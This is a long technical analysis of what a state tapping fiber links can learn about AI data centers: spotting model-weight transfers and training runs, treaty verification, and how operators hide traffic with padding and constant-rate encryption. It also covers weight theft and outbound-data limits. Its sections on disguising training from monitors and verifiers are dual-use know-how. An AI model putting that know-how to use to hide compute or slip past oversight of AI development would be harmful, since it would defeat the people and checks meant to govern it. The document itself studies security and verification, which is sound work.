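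Even a state that can separate the connections has to tell a model from other large files. According to *Congestion Control Mechanisms for Inter-Datacenter Networks* (2022), more than 90 percent of the bytes in data-center traffic come from transfers larger than 100 megabytes. A model is far larger than that, but so are many backups, databases and video collections. The busy link carries about 65,000 terabytes a day. If one-terabyte transfers made up a tenth of that, there would be about 6,500 a day, and only one or two would be a new model. At a campus that only answers queries, a one-terabyte transfer may be rare enough for the state to guess correctly that it is a model.

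### What the size reveals about the model

If the state isolated the burst and measured exactly 1 terabyte, the model could have 500 billion parameters at 16 bits, a trillion at 8 bits, or two trillion at 4 bits, and developers use all of these formats. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter Alibaba model at about 61 gigabytes in 16 bits and 31 gigabytes in 8. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose roughly 763 billion weights, including optional parts, fit into about 363 gigabytes, or just under 4 bits each.

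The same problem affects the largest public models. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and 865 gigabytes, or about 4.3 bits per parameter. An observer who assumed 8 bits would have estimated about half the actual number of parameters.

The file may also be a training checkpoint. To resume training, a developer usually needs two more numbers for each weight, often stored with the weight at 32 bits each. Such a checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per parameter, so a terabyte could hold a model of only 83 billion parameters. If the state doesn't know the format, its estimate of the parameter count therefore covers a more than twentyfold range. It can narrow the range if it knows that the site only answers queries, since such a site doesn't need a training checkpoint.

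The state can do much better with public models, because anyone can look up their file sizes. If a site downloads 865 gigabytes over a line with little other traffic, the state can probably identify the model by comparing that figure with published sizes. In August 2026, an updated V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters appeared at 893 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*). That is about 3 percent larger, a difference that a careful measurement could detect. Closed models have no published sizes to compare against, so a 3 percent increase could mean a new model or the old one packaged slightly differently.

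### Which sites have a copy, and when a release is near

Repeated transfers give the state better evidence than the size of a single transfer. If a site sends the same number of bytes to four other sites on one night, it has probably sent four copies of one file. If such a burst has reached the local campus a few days before each of the developer's last five releases, another burst suggests that a new release is near. The state would have to observe several releases to establish this pattern. Developers also distribute test versions that they never release to the public, which would cause false alarms.

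A host state can observe only the lines on its own territory. It may learn that the campus in Abu Dhabi received something the size of a model, but it would need help from an ally to learn whether a site in Texas received the same thing. The local information could still help a government that had bargained for access to the newest models check whether the operator had delivered one.

The location of copies would matter more under an international agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses keeping a model's weights at a small number of sites, because inspectors can monitor the model's use only if they monitor every copy. Traffic records might give inspectors a reason to look at an undeclared site, but the absence of a burst of traffic would prove little, because a courier can carry a terabyte on a drive.

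Operators can also send weights through shared storage rather than directly to the receiver. Cursor's training cluster uploaded its weights to shared Amazon storage, and computing clusters in the United States and Europe each downloaded them from there. An observer near one of the European clusters could have seen a download from Amazon, which serves many customers, but not the training site's address.

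### Sending only the changes

When the receiving site already has an earlier version of the model, the operator can send only the differences. This works especially well during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each training step changes almost every weight slightly, but a common 16-bit format keeps so few digits that rounding erases most of the changes.

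*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in a 30-billion-parameter model, more than 99 percent of the weights changed in the trainer's high-precision copy, but fewer than 1 percent changed in the 16-bit copy that the trainer sends out. Sending only the positions and new values of the changed weights reduced each transfer by a factor of about 60 to 101 for models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, without any loss of accuracy. Cursor reports that the changes to its 1.04-trillion-parameter model came to "a handful of gigabytes" per step. A 100-gigabit-per-second wavelength can carry that in less than a second, and a counter that the carrier reads every five minutes would barely register it.

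These savings apply to the updates between consecutive training steps, which developers send to keep distant copies current during a run. A new release may be thousands of steps after the previous one, so many more weights will have changed. The number doesn't grow in proportion to the steps, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step, about three quarters of the changed positions had changed before. Nobody has published how large the difference between two commercial releases usually is.

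A model trained from scratch has nothing useful in common with its predecessor, so the operator must send all of it the first time. Sending only the changes between versions therefore hides later updates much better than it hides the arrival of a new model.

### Yahoo's mailboxes

The closest historical case comes from MUSCULAR, the tap on Google's and Yahoo's private links. In July 2012 Yahoo began moving entire email accounts between its data centers in its own Narchive format. According to NSA (2013), a set of internal notes dated February 28, the agency's engineers had to write software to unpack the format. The mailboxes then took up 15 of the 60 gigabytes a day that one interception site could send to PINWALE, an NSA database of message content.

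The transfers put pressure on the NSA's storage but did not overwhelm it. They used a quarter of one site's daily allowance, and engineers expected the amount to double after an upgrade that summer. Analysts complained that old messages were "diluting" their work, and 59 percent of the messages the agency examined were more than 180 days old. The engineers asked to stop forwarding messages older than six months, which would have saved about 8.9 gigabytes a day, while the interception site kept its own copy and continued to extract the metadata.

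The NSA noticed that Yahoo was moving data in bulk but, according to the notes, did not know why. Users might have moved, or Yahoo might have been backing up foreign servers in the United States. The agency also could not predict which account Yahoo would transfer next. It had these problems even though it could read every message, since Yahoo had not encrypted the links. A state with only ciphertext would find it even harder to determine the purpose of a transfer.

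The case is also weak evidence that volume alone would have exposed the transfers. The 15 gigabytes a day is what the site forwarded after filtering, not all the traffic on Yahoo's fiber. The engineers recognized the mailboxes by their format, which good encryption would have hidden. A one-terabyte model would be much more conspicuous. It equals more than two months of the forwarded mail and might cross the line in minutes.

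### Knowing that weights moved and having them

A state that correctly identifies a weight transfer knows its date, its approximate size and perhaps the two sites involved. It can't run the model, query it or copy its abilities. The state could recover a usable model from recorded ciphertext only if it later obtained the key.

Knowing about the transfer makes theft by other means easier. The state can keep one terabyte of traffic instead of recording everything that enters the campus for months. It also knows that the weights are now on machines inside the building, so it can decide when to send an official or recruit a technician. Ciphertext therefore discloses something useful to a state that already intends to steal the model. The knowledge is often of little use to a state with no such plans, since many operators announce which models they offer in which regions.

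A model's owner can use the same arithmetic to notice a theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. Because the weights are large, a thief must either send an unusual amount of data, which security staff can notice and block, or take a long time. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to send. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time.

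*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing such a limit in hardware and basing it on the model's size, so that it still works if monitoring misses a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that a server may send a message only in reply to a request.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair a model afterward could compress it much further than operators normally do, so owners may need to set lower limits on outgoing traffic than the size of the stored file suggests. Compressing the model's answers, as studied in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), could allow tighter limits without slowing the service.

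Outbound limits protect against an intruder who tries to send the weights out, but not against a host state that copies a legitimate transfer, because a splitter on the carrier's fiber adds nothing to the owner's byte count. A site that only answers queries can keep a low limit all year, since weights come in and mostly text goes out. But a training campus has to make an exception each time it sends a model abroad, and its staff must then check that the number of bytes sent matches the size of the file they meant to send.

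## Whether a training run shows in traffic patterns

A weight transfer is over in minutes or hours, but a large training run can last for months, so a host state has far longer to notice it. The state would look for a workload signature, a pattern seen from outside that sets one kind of computing work apart from others. A useful signature of training passes three tests:

1. It appears whenever training happens, so the state does not miss runs.
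2. It is rare at other times, so the state does not raise false alarms.
3. It is costly to fake, so an operator cannot cheaply hide a run or imitate one.

Without an experiment on a data center's outside fibers, the closest evidence comes from published figures on how training systems use networks and from research on verifying AI treaties. Any conclusion about whether a host state could detect a training run is inferred from these sources and depends most on whether the operator keeps the run in one building.

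### A run inside one building

In each step of training, groups of chips process different pieces of text, and each group computes gradients, the numbers that give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change, so they all start the next step with identical weights. *HALoS* (2025) describes this as the standard way to train large language models. Its example is Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and needed about 16,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit network connection, in a single data center.

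Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated the traffic for this model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed groups of 128 chips and steps of 6.2 seconds. In each step, a group sends about 812 gigabytes of gradients and receives the same amount, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. It also takes in 278 kilobytes of training text per step, or 45 kilobytes a second. The gradient traffic, none of which leaves the building, is almost three million times the text intake.

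A site with 128 such groups would take in about 46 megabits of text a second, which many home broadband lines could carry. Images or video would need much more bandwidth. An operator can also copy all the training data to the site beforehand, so that nothing has to come in during the run.

Checkpoints are more conspicuous. A resumable checkpoint usually needs 12 bytes per parameter, so one for a model of this size is about 4.9 terabytes and would fill a 100-gigabit wavelength for six and a half minutes. If the operator sent one abroad every night, the state would see a regular burst of constant size. Nightly database backups are also regular, but their size usually changes from day to day. The state can't rely on this pattern to detect training, though, because the operator can simply keep its checkpoints on site, where the main drawback is the risk of losing them in a fire.

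The state might instead learn something from the lack of traffic. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply that the same 16,000 chips would produce roughly a million tokens a second if they were answering users' questions. Chatbot services add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token they stream, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The site would then send about 1.6 gigabits a second at full load, and the rate would rise and fall with its customers' waking hours. A campus that sends almost nothing at any hour is probably not running a busy chatbot. It might be training a model, but it might also be simulating weather, standing half empty, or processing documents in bulk and returning the answers as compact files. Bulk processing on those chips could need as little as 17 megabits a second.

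A tap at the edge of the site can miss a run even when the observer has the operator's help. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data center, so that an inspector could later check the operator's account of its work. They put it inside the building, behind the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic, because packets are still encrypted when they reach the outer router. They write that even there, the device would not directly stop hidden computation, but would make it hard to get the results out. To observe the computation itself, inspectors would need more taps on the internal network.

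### A run across several sites

When an operator divides a run between sites, some of the internal traffic has to cross the fiber between them. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini in several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google used several buildings near one another for Gemini 2.5. Google used data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model, trains on different data, and combines its gradients with those of the other sites before updating the weights. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated fiber network linked its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train models together.

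Suppose two campuses split the Llama run, and at each step each campus added up its own chips' gradients and sent the 812-gigabyte result to the other. With a step every 6.2 seconds, traffic would average just over 1 terabit a second in each direction. On a 10-terabit link, the gradients could cross in about two thirds of a second, and the link would then be quiet for five and a half seconds while the chips computed. MACsec and IPsec would not hide this rhythm from a tap. A carrier that reads its equipment's byte counters every five minutes would see only a steady rate of about 1 terabit a second.

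This pattern passes the first two tests fairly well. Both directions carry the same volume every few seconds, day and night, for weeks, whereas backups flow mostly one way and users' requests rise and fall with the time of day. Smaller models produce the same rhythm with less data, but *ScaleAcross* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of megabytes every few seconds even for models of moderate size.

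Long-distance bandwidth is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to communicate less. In the DiLoCo family of methods, developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time when training a model of 5 billion parameters. With one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites round the numbers they exchange to 4 bits. With five-second steps, these figures fall to 40, 0.68 and 0.17. Because the rate depends so much on the method and the step time, an observer who measured only the average rate could not work out the size of the model.

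The method also works outside simulation. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, less than a tenth of a percent of the traffic on a link carrying 6 terabits a second. It is less certain that the savings hold for frontier models, which are far larger. Scher and Thiergart guessed that the Llama run might need to exchange data only every 100 steps, compressed a hundredfold. Two sites would then exchange about 8 gigabytes every 620 seconds. They based this on tests with models of 150 million to 1.1 billion parameters and on a compression method that its developers had tried only for fine-tuning. They call the estimate a large source of error.

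An operator can also split the model between sites, a method called pipeline parallelism. One site runs the first layers and sends its intermediate results to a second site, which runs the rest and sends gradients back. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested this on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centers. In Llama 3 405B, the intermediate result for a single token is 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. If the operator divided the whole run between two sites, each would send the other about 0.7 terabits a second. The data would flow almost continuously, because the chips pass a batch through the model in small pieces. *PowerScale* (2026) calls pipeline parallelism highly inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks, so operators are more likely to use it between neighboring sites with their own fiber.

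One training job can therefore produce very different traffic. The figures below are for Llama 3 405B and rest on Scher and Thiergart's assumptions.

| Arrangement | What crosses the operator's outside links | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One building | Training text, inward | 46 megabits a second |
| Two sites, exchange at every step | Gradients | 1 terabit a second each way |
| Two sites, each with half of the layers | Intermediate results one way, gradients the other | 0.7 terabits a second each way |
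| Two sites, compressed exchange every 100 steps | Total changes to the weights | 105 megabits a second each way |

### Finding a faint rhythm

The state could detect even the smallest of these exchanges between sites because they repeat. The 8 gigabytes sent every 620 seconds might cross a link that carries 6 terabits a second, where traffic in any one second normally varies by 2 percent, or 15 gigabytes. A single exchange would be lost in that variation, but a month contains about 4,200 of them. The state could cut a month's record of the link into 620-second pieces and average them second by second. This would reduce random variation by the square root of the number of pieces, about 65, to 0.23 gigabytes, and an 8-gigabyte exchange would then stand out clearly. The state would not know the interval in advance, but a computer can try thousands of them.

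This calculation overstates how easily the state could detect a training run, because it assumes that each exchange fits within one second, that the interval never changes, and that no other traffic on the link is periodic. Real training steps vary in length, and if the interval drifted by a few seconds from one exchange to the next, the peak would disappear from the average. Plenty of ordinary software also runs every ten minutes. No known study has tried the method on a real inter-site link.

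Some training methods produce no common rhythm to detect in the traffic. In *HALoS*, the chips in each region report to a local server, and a global server combines the regions' results without making them wait for one another. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports that letting sites update at different times gave 11.7 percent worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for the same amount of training data. GeoMesh is a competing method that keeps the sites in step, so its developers had a reason to emphasize the penalty, but the figure is still a rough guide to how much model quality an operator would lose by removing the rhythm this way.

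Another proposal would make it harder to count the participating sites. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* suggests placing programmable chips at the edge of the long-distance network to copy each site's update to the others and add up the incoming updates. Someone tapping the fiber beside one campus would see one update leave and one combined update arrive, whether two or ten sites took part. But a machine normally has to read updates to add them up, so an operator that put one in a carrier's exchange would expose the updates themselves.

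### Reinforcement learning split between sites

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips can attempt tasks with the current model while another, the trainer, adjusts the weights. The two groups can be in different places. The trainer sends the first group new weights and receives samples, the text of the attempts.

Suppose the trainer sends a complete copy of a one-trillion-parameter model every ten minutes. At 8 bits per parameter, each copy is 1 terabyte, so the traffic averages about 13 gigabits a second. It would come in bursts, filling a 100-gigabit wavelength for 80 seconds and leaving it nearly idle for the remaining 520.

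The remote chips send back much less data. If they produce a million tokens a second and send each token as a 17-bit number, with another 32 bits for the probability the model gave it, the samples amount to 49 megabits a second, or 3.7 gigabytes in ten minutes. The state would repeatedly see 1,000 gigabytes go one way and fewer than four come back. Few other workloads look like this. A site that answers questions might receive a new model every few weeks. Companies copy databases between sites every few minutes, but the size of those copies varies with how much business they have done, while full copies of one model are all the same size.

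A trainer that sends only the changed weights, as Cursor's did, would be much harder to spot. Five gigabytes every ten minutes averages 67 megabits a second, not much more than the samples coming back, and neither stream would stand out on a busy link. Developers adopt the technique to save time and money, so the traffic signature could disappear even if no one tries to hide it.

### Evidence from research on verifying AI treaties

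The most careful work on recognizing training from outside is meant to help states check one another's compliance with future AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to do so, one of which uses network taps inside the data center. Taps on the connections between chips would show the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign hardware that moves terabytes a second. Taps between servers are easier to install but show less. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps further from the chips might supplement other checks more than provide an independent guarantee. All of these taps need unencrypted data or the key. Even then, nobody has worked out how to confirm from the copied data that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

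A host state at a landing station is further from the chips than any of these positions, and Scher and Thiergart's figures suggest how much harder that distance makes it to tell training from question-answering. By their figures, a group of 128 chips takes in 85 kilobytes of text a second when the model answers questions, while conventional training needs 131 gigabytes of gradients a second, about 1.5 million times as much. With compressed exchanges every 100 steps, training needs 13.1 megabytes a second, which is still about 150 times as much as question-answering. The gap nearly disappears at the edge of the campus, where the question-answering traffic of 128 groups adds up to 87 megabits a second and a campus taking part in a training run needs to send only one combined update, averaging 105 megabits a second.

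A single group of chips needs far more outside bandwidth for a shared training run than for answering questions, so Scher and Thiergart propose using this gap to prevent training instead of detecting it. Inspectors would limit each group's outside connection to about 1 megabit a second, which is enough for questions and answers but makes a shared training run impractically slow. They would also put the chips in a shielded enclosure to block hidden radio links. A host state with access only to the carrier's network cannot install these limits.

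Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about classifying work by measurements such as power draw and network activity. An operator can split a large run among several small data centers, each of which looks harmless. It could also make training resemble inference by running about 20 percent slower, a slowdown they think a government would accept. Baker and colleagues rank such classification among the supplementary checks because it is too coarse to show what kind of model someone is developing. They also warn that an operator might maintain an expected pattern, such as bandwidth over time, while freeing some chips for undeclared work.

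Better access improves the results a great deal. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from readings taken inside the chips, such as power and temperature. Accuracy was 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs. They assume that the operator cannot tamper with the readings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly read an operator's code and record the traffic and power use it produces, as a baseline for later comparison. Labeled recordings of this kind explain much of the success of traffic analysis on chatbots and AI agents. After removing all information about size and volume, Pouryousef and colleagues could still identify a team of agents' task, out of ten possible tasks, 54 to 59 percent of the time, but they had recorded every task themselves beforehand.

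The verifiers in these papers have the operator's cooperation, access to the building, or both, while a host state intercepting traffic at the cable has neither. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence, which includes intercepting signals, as one method that could work without cooperation, but they call its effectiveness unclear.

The host state has an advantage over a treaty inspector, who must catch a government that is determined to cheat and be sure enough to accuse it in public. The host state may be watching a company that has not disguised its traffic, and an intelligence service can act on a guess that is right two times in three. The warnings about faked patterns therefore matter less for an ordinary commercial operator, but the host state still loses as much information with distance as an inspector does.

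### What a host state could infer

If a training run stays inside one building, the host state could do little more than guess from traffic alone that it is happening. The state could be fairly confident that the campus is not serving large numbers of chatbot users, but it would still have to choose among the remaining explanations. If the campus regularly sent checkpoints off-site, training would be the most likely explanation.

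If two sites exchange gradients at every step of a run, the state could probably conclude that both were working on one training job, provided the link is not too busy and the encryption leaves idle gaps visible. Few other programs exchange equal amounts of data in both directions every few seconds over long distances. The state could date the start of the run to within minutes. The end is harder to date, because an interruption may be a fault or a pause for tests, and Google DeepMind designed Decoupled DiLoCo so that training continues when part of the system fails. Full copies of a model that arrive every ten minutes would support a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning.

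The state would find it harder to tell how large the run was. A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

When sites exchange gradients, the state could infer something about the number of parameters from the traffic volume, but nothing about the number of tokens. An 812-gigabyte set of gradients could belong to a model with 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 203 billion at 32. When the sites divide the layers between them, the volume instead grows with the number of tokens, and the state would have to guess the number of parameters. Compression would spoil either measurement. Traffic volume also doesn't show what the model is for or what data the developer used.

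Optical-layer encryption would hide the rhythm of the traffic and everything else about the link except its capacity. The capacity could still be informative, since an operator that leases several 400-gigabit wavelengths between two otherwise quiet campuses must have a use for them. The domestic links of a dispersed campus, like the one the UAE is reported to be planning, would give the state its best view, because its own carriers could observe both ends of every exchange. The host state can also compare the traffic with other signals, such as the campus's electricity use, cooling water demand and customs records of imported chips.

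## Hiding size, timing and volume, and what it costs

An operator can keep the host state from seeing the regular traffic pattern of a training run or the burst of traffic from a weight transfer. Traffic-flow confidentiality means hiding who communicates, when and how much, rather than what they say. Operators mainly use padding, which disguises the length of messages, and cover traffic, which fills quiet periods with dummy messages. The sender has to add both before encrypting, because an observer could otherwise recognize the filler and ignore it.

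Governments have long wanted this protection. The NSA's KW-26, which encrypted teleprinter lines from the late 1950s, sent a continuous stream of characters whether or not there was a message to send, so an eavesdropper could not tell when messages passed. TLS, IPsec, MACsec and optical-layer encryption can all do something similar for a data center, but they differ in how much they hide, and some of the features are specified but little used in practice.

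### Padded records in TLS

In TLS 1.3 the sender can add zeros to the end of a record before encrypting it. The receiver decrypts the record, scans backward to the first byte that isn't zero, and discards everything after it. The specification has no rule for how much to pad, which Rescorla calls a complex topic. OpenSSL can round every record up to a multiple of a chosen length (Jeliński, 2022, *TLS1.3 record padding*). With a length of 4,096 bytes, a 1,000-byte message would look the same size as any other message of up to about 4,000 bytes, but sending it would take roughly four times the data.

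Padding individual records does little to hide the size of a large file. A terabyte of weights fills about 61 million maximum-size records, which have no room for padding. To disguise the size, the sender has to add dummy records, which TLS 1.3 allows and which can also fill the pauses between messages. An observer could still read the servers' addresses and ports.

Most programs do not pad unless a developer asks for it. Ueno confirmed in *enabling padding for TLS 1.3 (RFC-8446 TLS Rev 1.3 spec)* (2025) that GnuTLS, a widely used encryption library, had no general switch for padding in April 2025, so each application had to request it. The GnuTLS manual also warns that padding cannot completely hide the length, because differences in processing time can reveal it. An observer at a landing station would find these tiny differences hard to measure. A simpler mistake in Java's TLS software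 was more damaging. Jeliński noticed in 2022 that it added exactly 16 zeros to every record, so an observer only had to subtract another 16 bytes to recover the length.

In March 2026, a developer proposed padding for the Linux kernel's TLS. Sabrina Dubroca (2026), another kernel developer, replied that such features seemed interesting only for "very paranoid users," but added that better statistical methods might have made the attacks more realistic. The chatbot experiments suggest that they have, and an AI company has good reason to be cautious if its traffic crosses a carrier that the host state controls.

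### Constant-rate IPsec tunnels

IPsec has allowed padding and dummy packets since 2005, but the method wastes capacity because each encrypted packet holds only one original packet. To make all packets look alike, a gateway must pad even a 40-byte acknowledgment to full size. Hopps calculates in *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* that a stream of 40-byte packets would then use only 2.6 percent of a 10-gigabit line. A 1,500-byte packet does not fit inside another 1,500-byte packet once the extra headers are added, so the gateway has to split it across two, and the usable capacity falls to 49 percent.

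Hopps's specification, which the IETF published in 2023, solves this by treating the traffic as one continuous stream and cutting it into equal pieces. If packets of 750, 750, 60, 240 and 3,000 bytes arrive at the gateway, it packs them end to end into four equal packets and pads the unused 800 bytes of the last one. About 94 percent of capacity is usable whatever the size of the original packets, nearly as much as ordinary IPsec achieves with full-size packets.

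The gateway sends these packets at a fixed rate:

packets per second = bandwidth of the tunnel ÷ size of each packet

A 100-gigabit tunnel with 1,500-byte packets sends about 8.3 million packets a second, whether the site is transferring a model or is idle. An observer sees the addresses of the two gateways and the rate the operator chose, but no bursts or pauses. Hopps also recommends that gateways stop copying the priority marking from the inner packet to the outer one.

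A tunnel that never slows down can crowd out other customers' traffic. Hopps therefore allows a constant rate only where the operator has full administrative control over the path, as it might on its own leased fiber. Over a carrier's ordinary internet service, the gateway has to slow down when the network is congested. Anyone can observe these changes in rate, but they reveal nothing about the traffic inside the tunnel unless that traffic is itself causing the congestion. A training job could cause this problem if it also sent a great deal of data outside the tunnel over the same line.

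Operators cannot yet get this protection from the most common free software. Linux has supported the new packing method since version 6.14, but it does not yet send at a constant rate or pad small packets, according to strongSwan's *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the documentation of a widely used IPsec program. Because the setting is called "iptfs," after the standard's name for traffic-flow security, an administrator could easily switch it on and assume the tunnel now hides its traffic pattern. If the gateway at the other end doesn't support the method, the software automatically falls back to an ordinary tunnel. Commercial gateways may do better, but there are no public figures on how many operators use constant-rate tunnels.

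### MACsec privacy frames and channels

Ordinary MACsec leaves the length and timing of every frame visible. IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023), an amendment to the standard, defines a way to carry one or more user frames, plus padding, inside the encrypted part of another frame. The sender chooses the size and timing of these outer frames, and can balance privacy against efficiency and delay.

*MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk and Seaman, 2022) describes two ways to use MAC privacy protection. A privacy frame hides the original hardware addresses and can pad the contents up to a set length. It adds little delay, but an observer can still see when the sender transmits. A privacy channel sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals and packs the users' frames into them, splitting some where necessary. This also hides the timing but adds somewhat more delay. The equipment chooses between a privacy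 frame, a privacy channel and no extra protection according to the priority of the user's frame. An operator that left a training job's traffic in an unprotected class would therefore expose the traffic's timing pattern even with the feature installed.

The design suits links between data centers. Fedyk and Seaman had in mind fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth and "highly motivated adversaries with considerable resources." They saw no need to hide that an operator uses the protection, so a state could probably recognize a privacy channel but not tell how much real traffic it carries.

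They also mention that users with these needs already relied on MACsec with nonstandard extensions, which suggests some demand before the amendment. The standard is now free to download, and IEEE is preparing a revision. Public deployment figures for the amendment are lacking, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do not mention the amendment in the accounts of their encryption described earlier.

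### A wavelength that transmits all the time

Optical-layer encryption provides most of this protection as a side effect, because the equipment transmits constantly and encrypts the idle signal too. Operators need no padding policy or dummy files, and they can't forget to enable the protection for one class of traffic. Of the four cloud companies, only Amazon lists optical-layer encryption among the ways it protects links between its sites.

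The carrier's records still show the wavelength's two ends, its capacity and the date of the order. An order for a second wavelength shortly before a large run would be a clue. The operator can avoid this by leasing capacity long before needing it, but must pay for it in the meantime.

The protection also ends where the optical encryption ends, which may be at the landing station. An operator can cover the rest of the route by running a constant-rate IPsec tunnel inside the encrypted wavelength, so that the traffic still looks uniform after the optical encryption is removed.

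### What it costs to fill a line

The price depends mostly on how the operator pays for capacity. Suppose a 400-gigabit wavelength runs at full speed 30 percent of the time and is otherwise idle. It carries about 39 petabytes in each direction in a 30-day month. If the operator fills the gaps, it carries about 130 petabytes:

padded volume ÷ real volume = 1 ÷ share of capacity in use = 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3

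If the operator rents the whole wavelength at a fixed price, or attaches its own equipment to leased fiber, filling the gaps adds nothing to the bill and requires no extra fiber. If it pays by the gigabyte, as cloud customers often do, the bill rises to about 3.3 times the original. At an illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte, it would rise from $390,000 to $1.3 million a month.

Some carriers charge for peak speed instead. They measure the rate every five minutes, ignore the highest 5 percent of the readings, and bill for the highest one that remains. If the wavelength in this example runs at full speed for hours at a time, the operator already pays for the full 400 gigabits per second, so filling the idle time with padding costs nothing extra.

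An operator that pays by volume can save money by choosing a lower constant rate. A tunnel fixed at 200 gigabits per second would carry about 1.7 times the real traffic instead of 3.3 times. A one-terabyte model would then take at least 40 seconds to send instead of 20, a delay that hardly matters for a model release.

The rate of a constant-rate tunnel matters much more when two sites exchange gradients at every training step. In the Llama example, 812 gigabytes cross a 10-terabit link in about 0.65 seconds, and the whole step takes 6.2 seconds. A tunnel as wide as the link would preserve that speed but carry about 9.5 times the real volume. At 2 terabits, the exchange would take 3.25 seconds and each step would be about 40 percent longer, unless the chips could do useful work while they waited. Operators that split training runs usually have dedicated fiber, so they would probably fill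 the whole link. Their main cost would be equipment that can generate and encrypt a constant stream at that speed.

An operator that only wants to hide weight transfers can do so with much less extra traffic by sending a two-terabyte file from one site to the other at the same hour every night. The file contains random data on most nights. When there is a new model, the operator sends that instead, padded to two terabytes. The dummy files add at most 60 terabytes a month, about 1,500 times less than the padding on the full wavelength. The state would learn that no model sent this way was larger than two terabytes, but not which night the model crossed. A new model must wait for the next nightly transfer, and the method does not hide the rhythm of a training run. That this method would work is an inference from how traffic analysis works, and no known study has tested it on an inter-site link.

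These defenses work only if the operator keeps them on all the time. If a company began padding its link a week before each release, the padding would be a better warning of the release than the transfer.

Filling a line also interferes with the owner's checks on outgoing data, because a line that is always full looks the same during a theft. Security staff therefore have to count the bytes before the equipment adds padding. A thief who controlled that equipment could still replace some of the padding with model weights without raising the count, so the equipment needs as much protection as the encryption keys.

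### RAND's five levels and the SL5 Standard

Public guidance on protecting model weights has mostly addressed theft rather than traffic patterns. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the type of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
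|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

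Nevo and colleagues included the ability to intercept communications infrastructure among the resources of attackers at their top two levels. A host state willing to use its carriers against the operator to get a model would therefore belong there. They were concerned with theft, so a state that learned only the date of a weight transfer would not have succeeded by their measure. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national program to reach the top security level.

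The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top level into specific requirements. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in March 2026 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Three of them bear directly on a host state's cables:

- Every link between two sites must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers.
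- The machines that hold protected weights must sit in a "weight enclave," an isolated part of the network within a single building, and no two enclaves may have a direct network link.
- Any transfer too large for an enclave's limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media.

The two encryptors follow the NSA's two-layer rule but double the chances of an outage. If each encryptor works 99.9 percent of the time and blocks all traffic when it fails, the link will be down for about 17 hours a year instead of nine. The task force lists backup arrangements for such failures among its unsolved problems.

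The ban on links between enclaves goes further than encryption because it keeps weight transfers off the cable. A host state watching an enclave's building would have no terabyte burst to measure and no checkpoint to record. Other traffic, such as research data, could still cross encrypted links between the sites. The whole network must also have no outside connections, so it could not include a campus that serves public users. The draft is designed for training and for a developer's internal use of its models, and an operator could apply only some of its rules to a commercial site.

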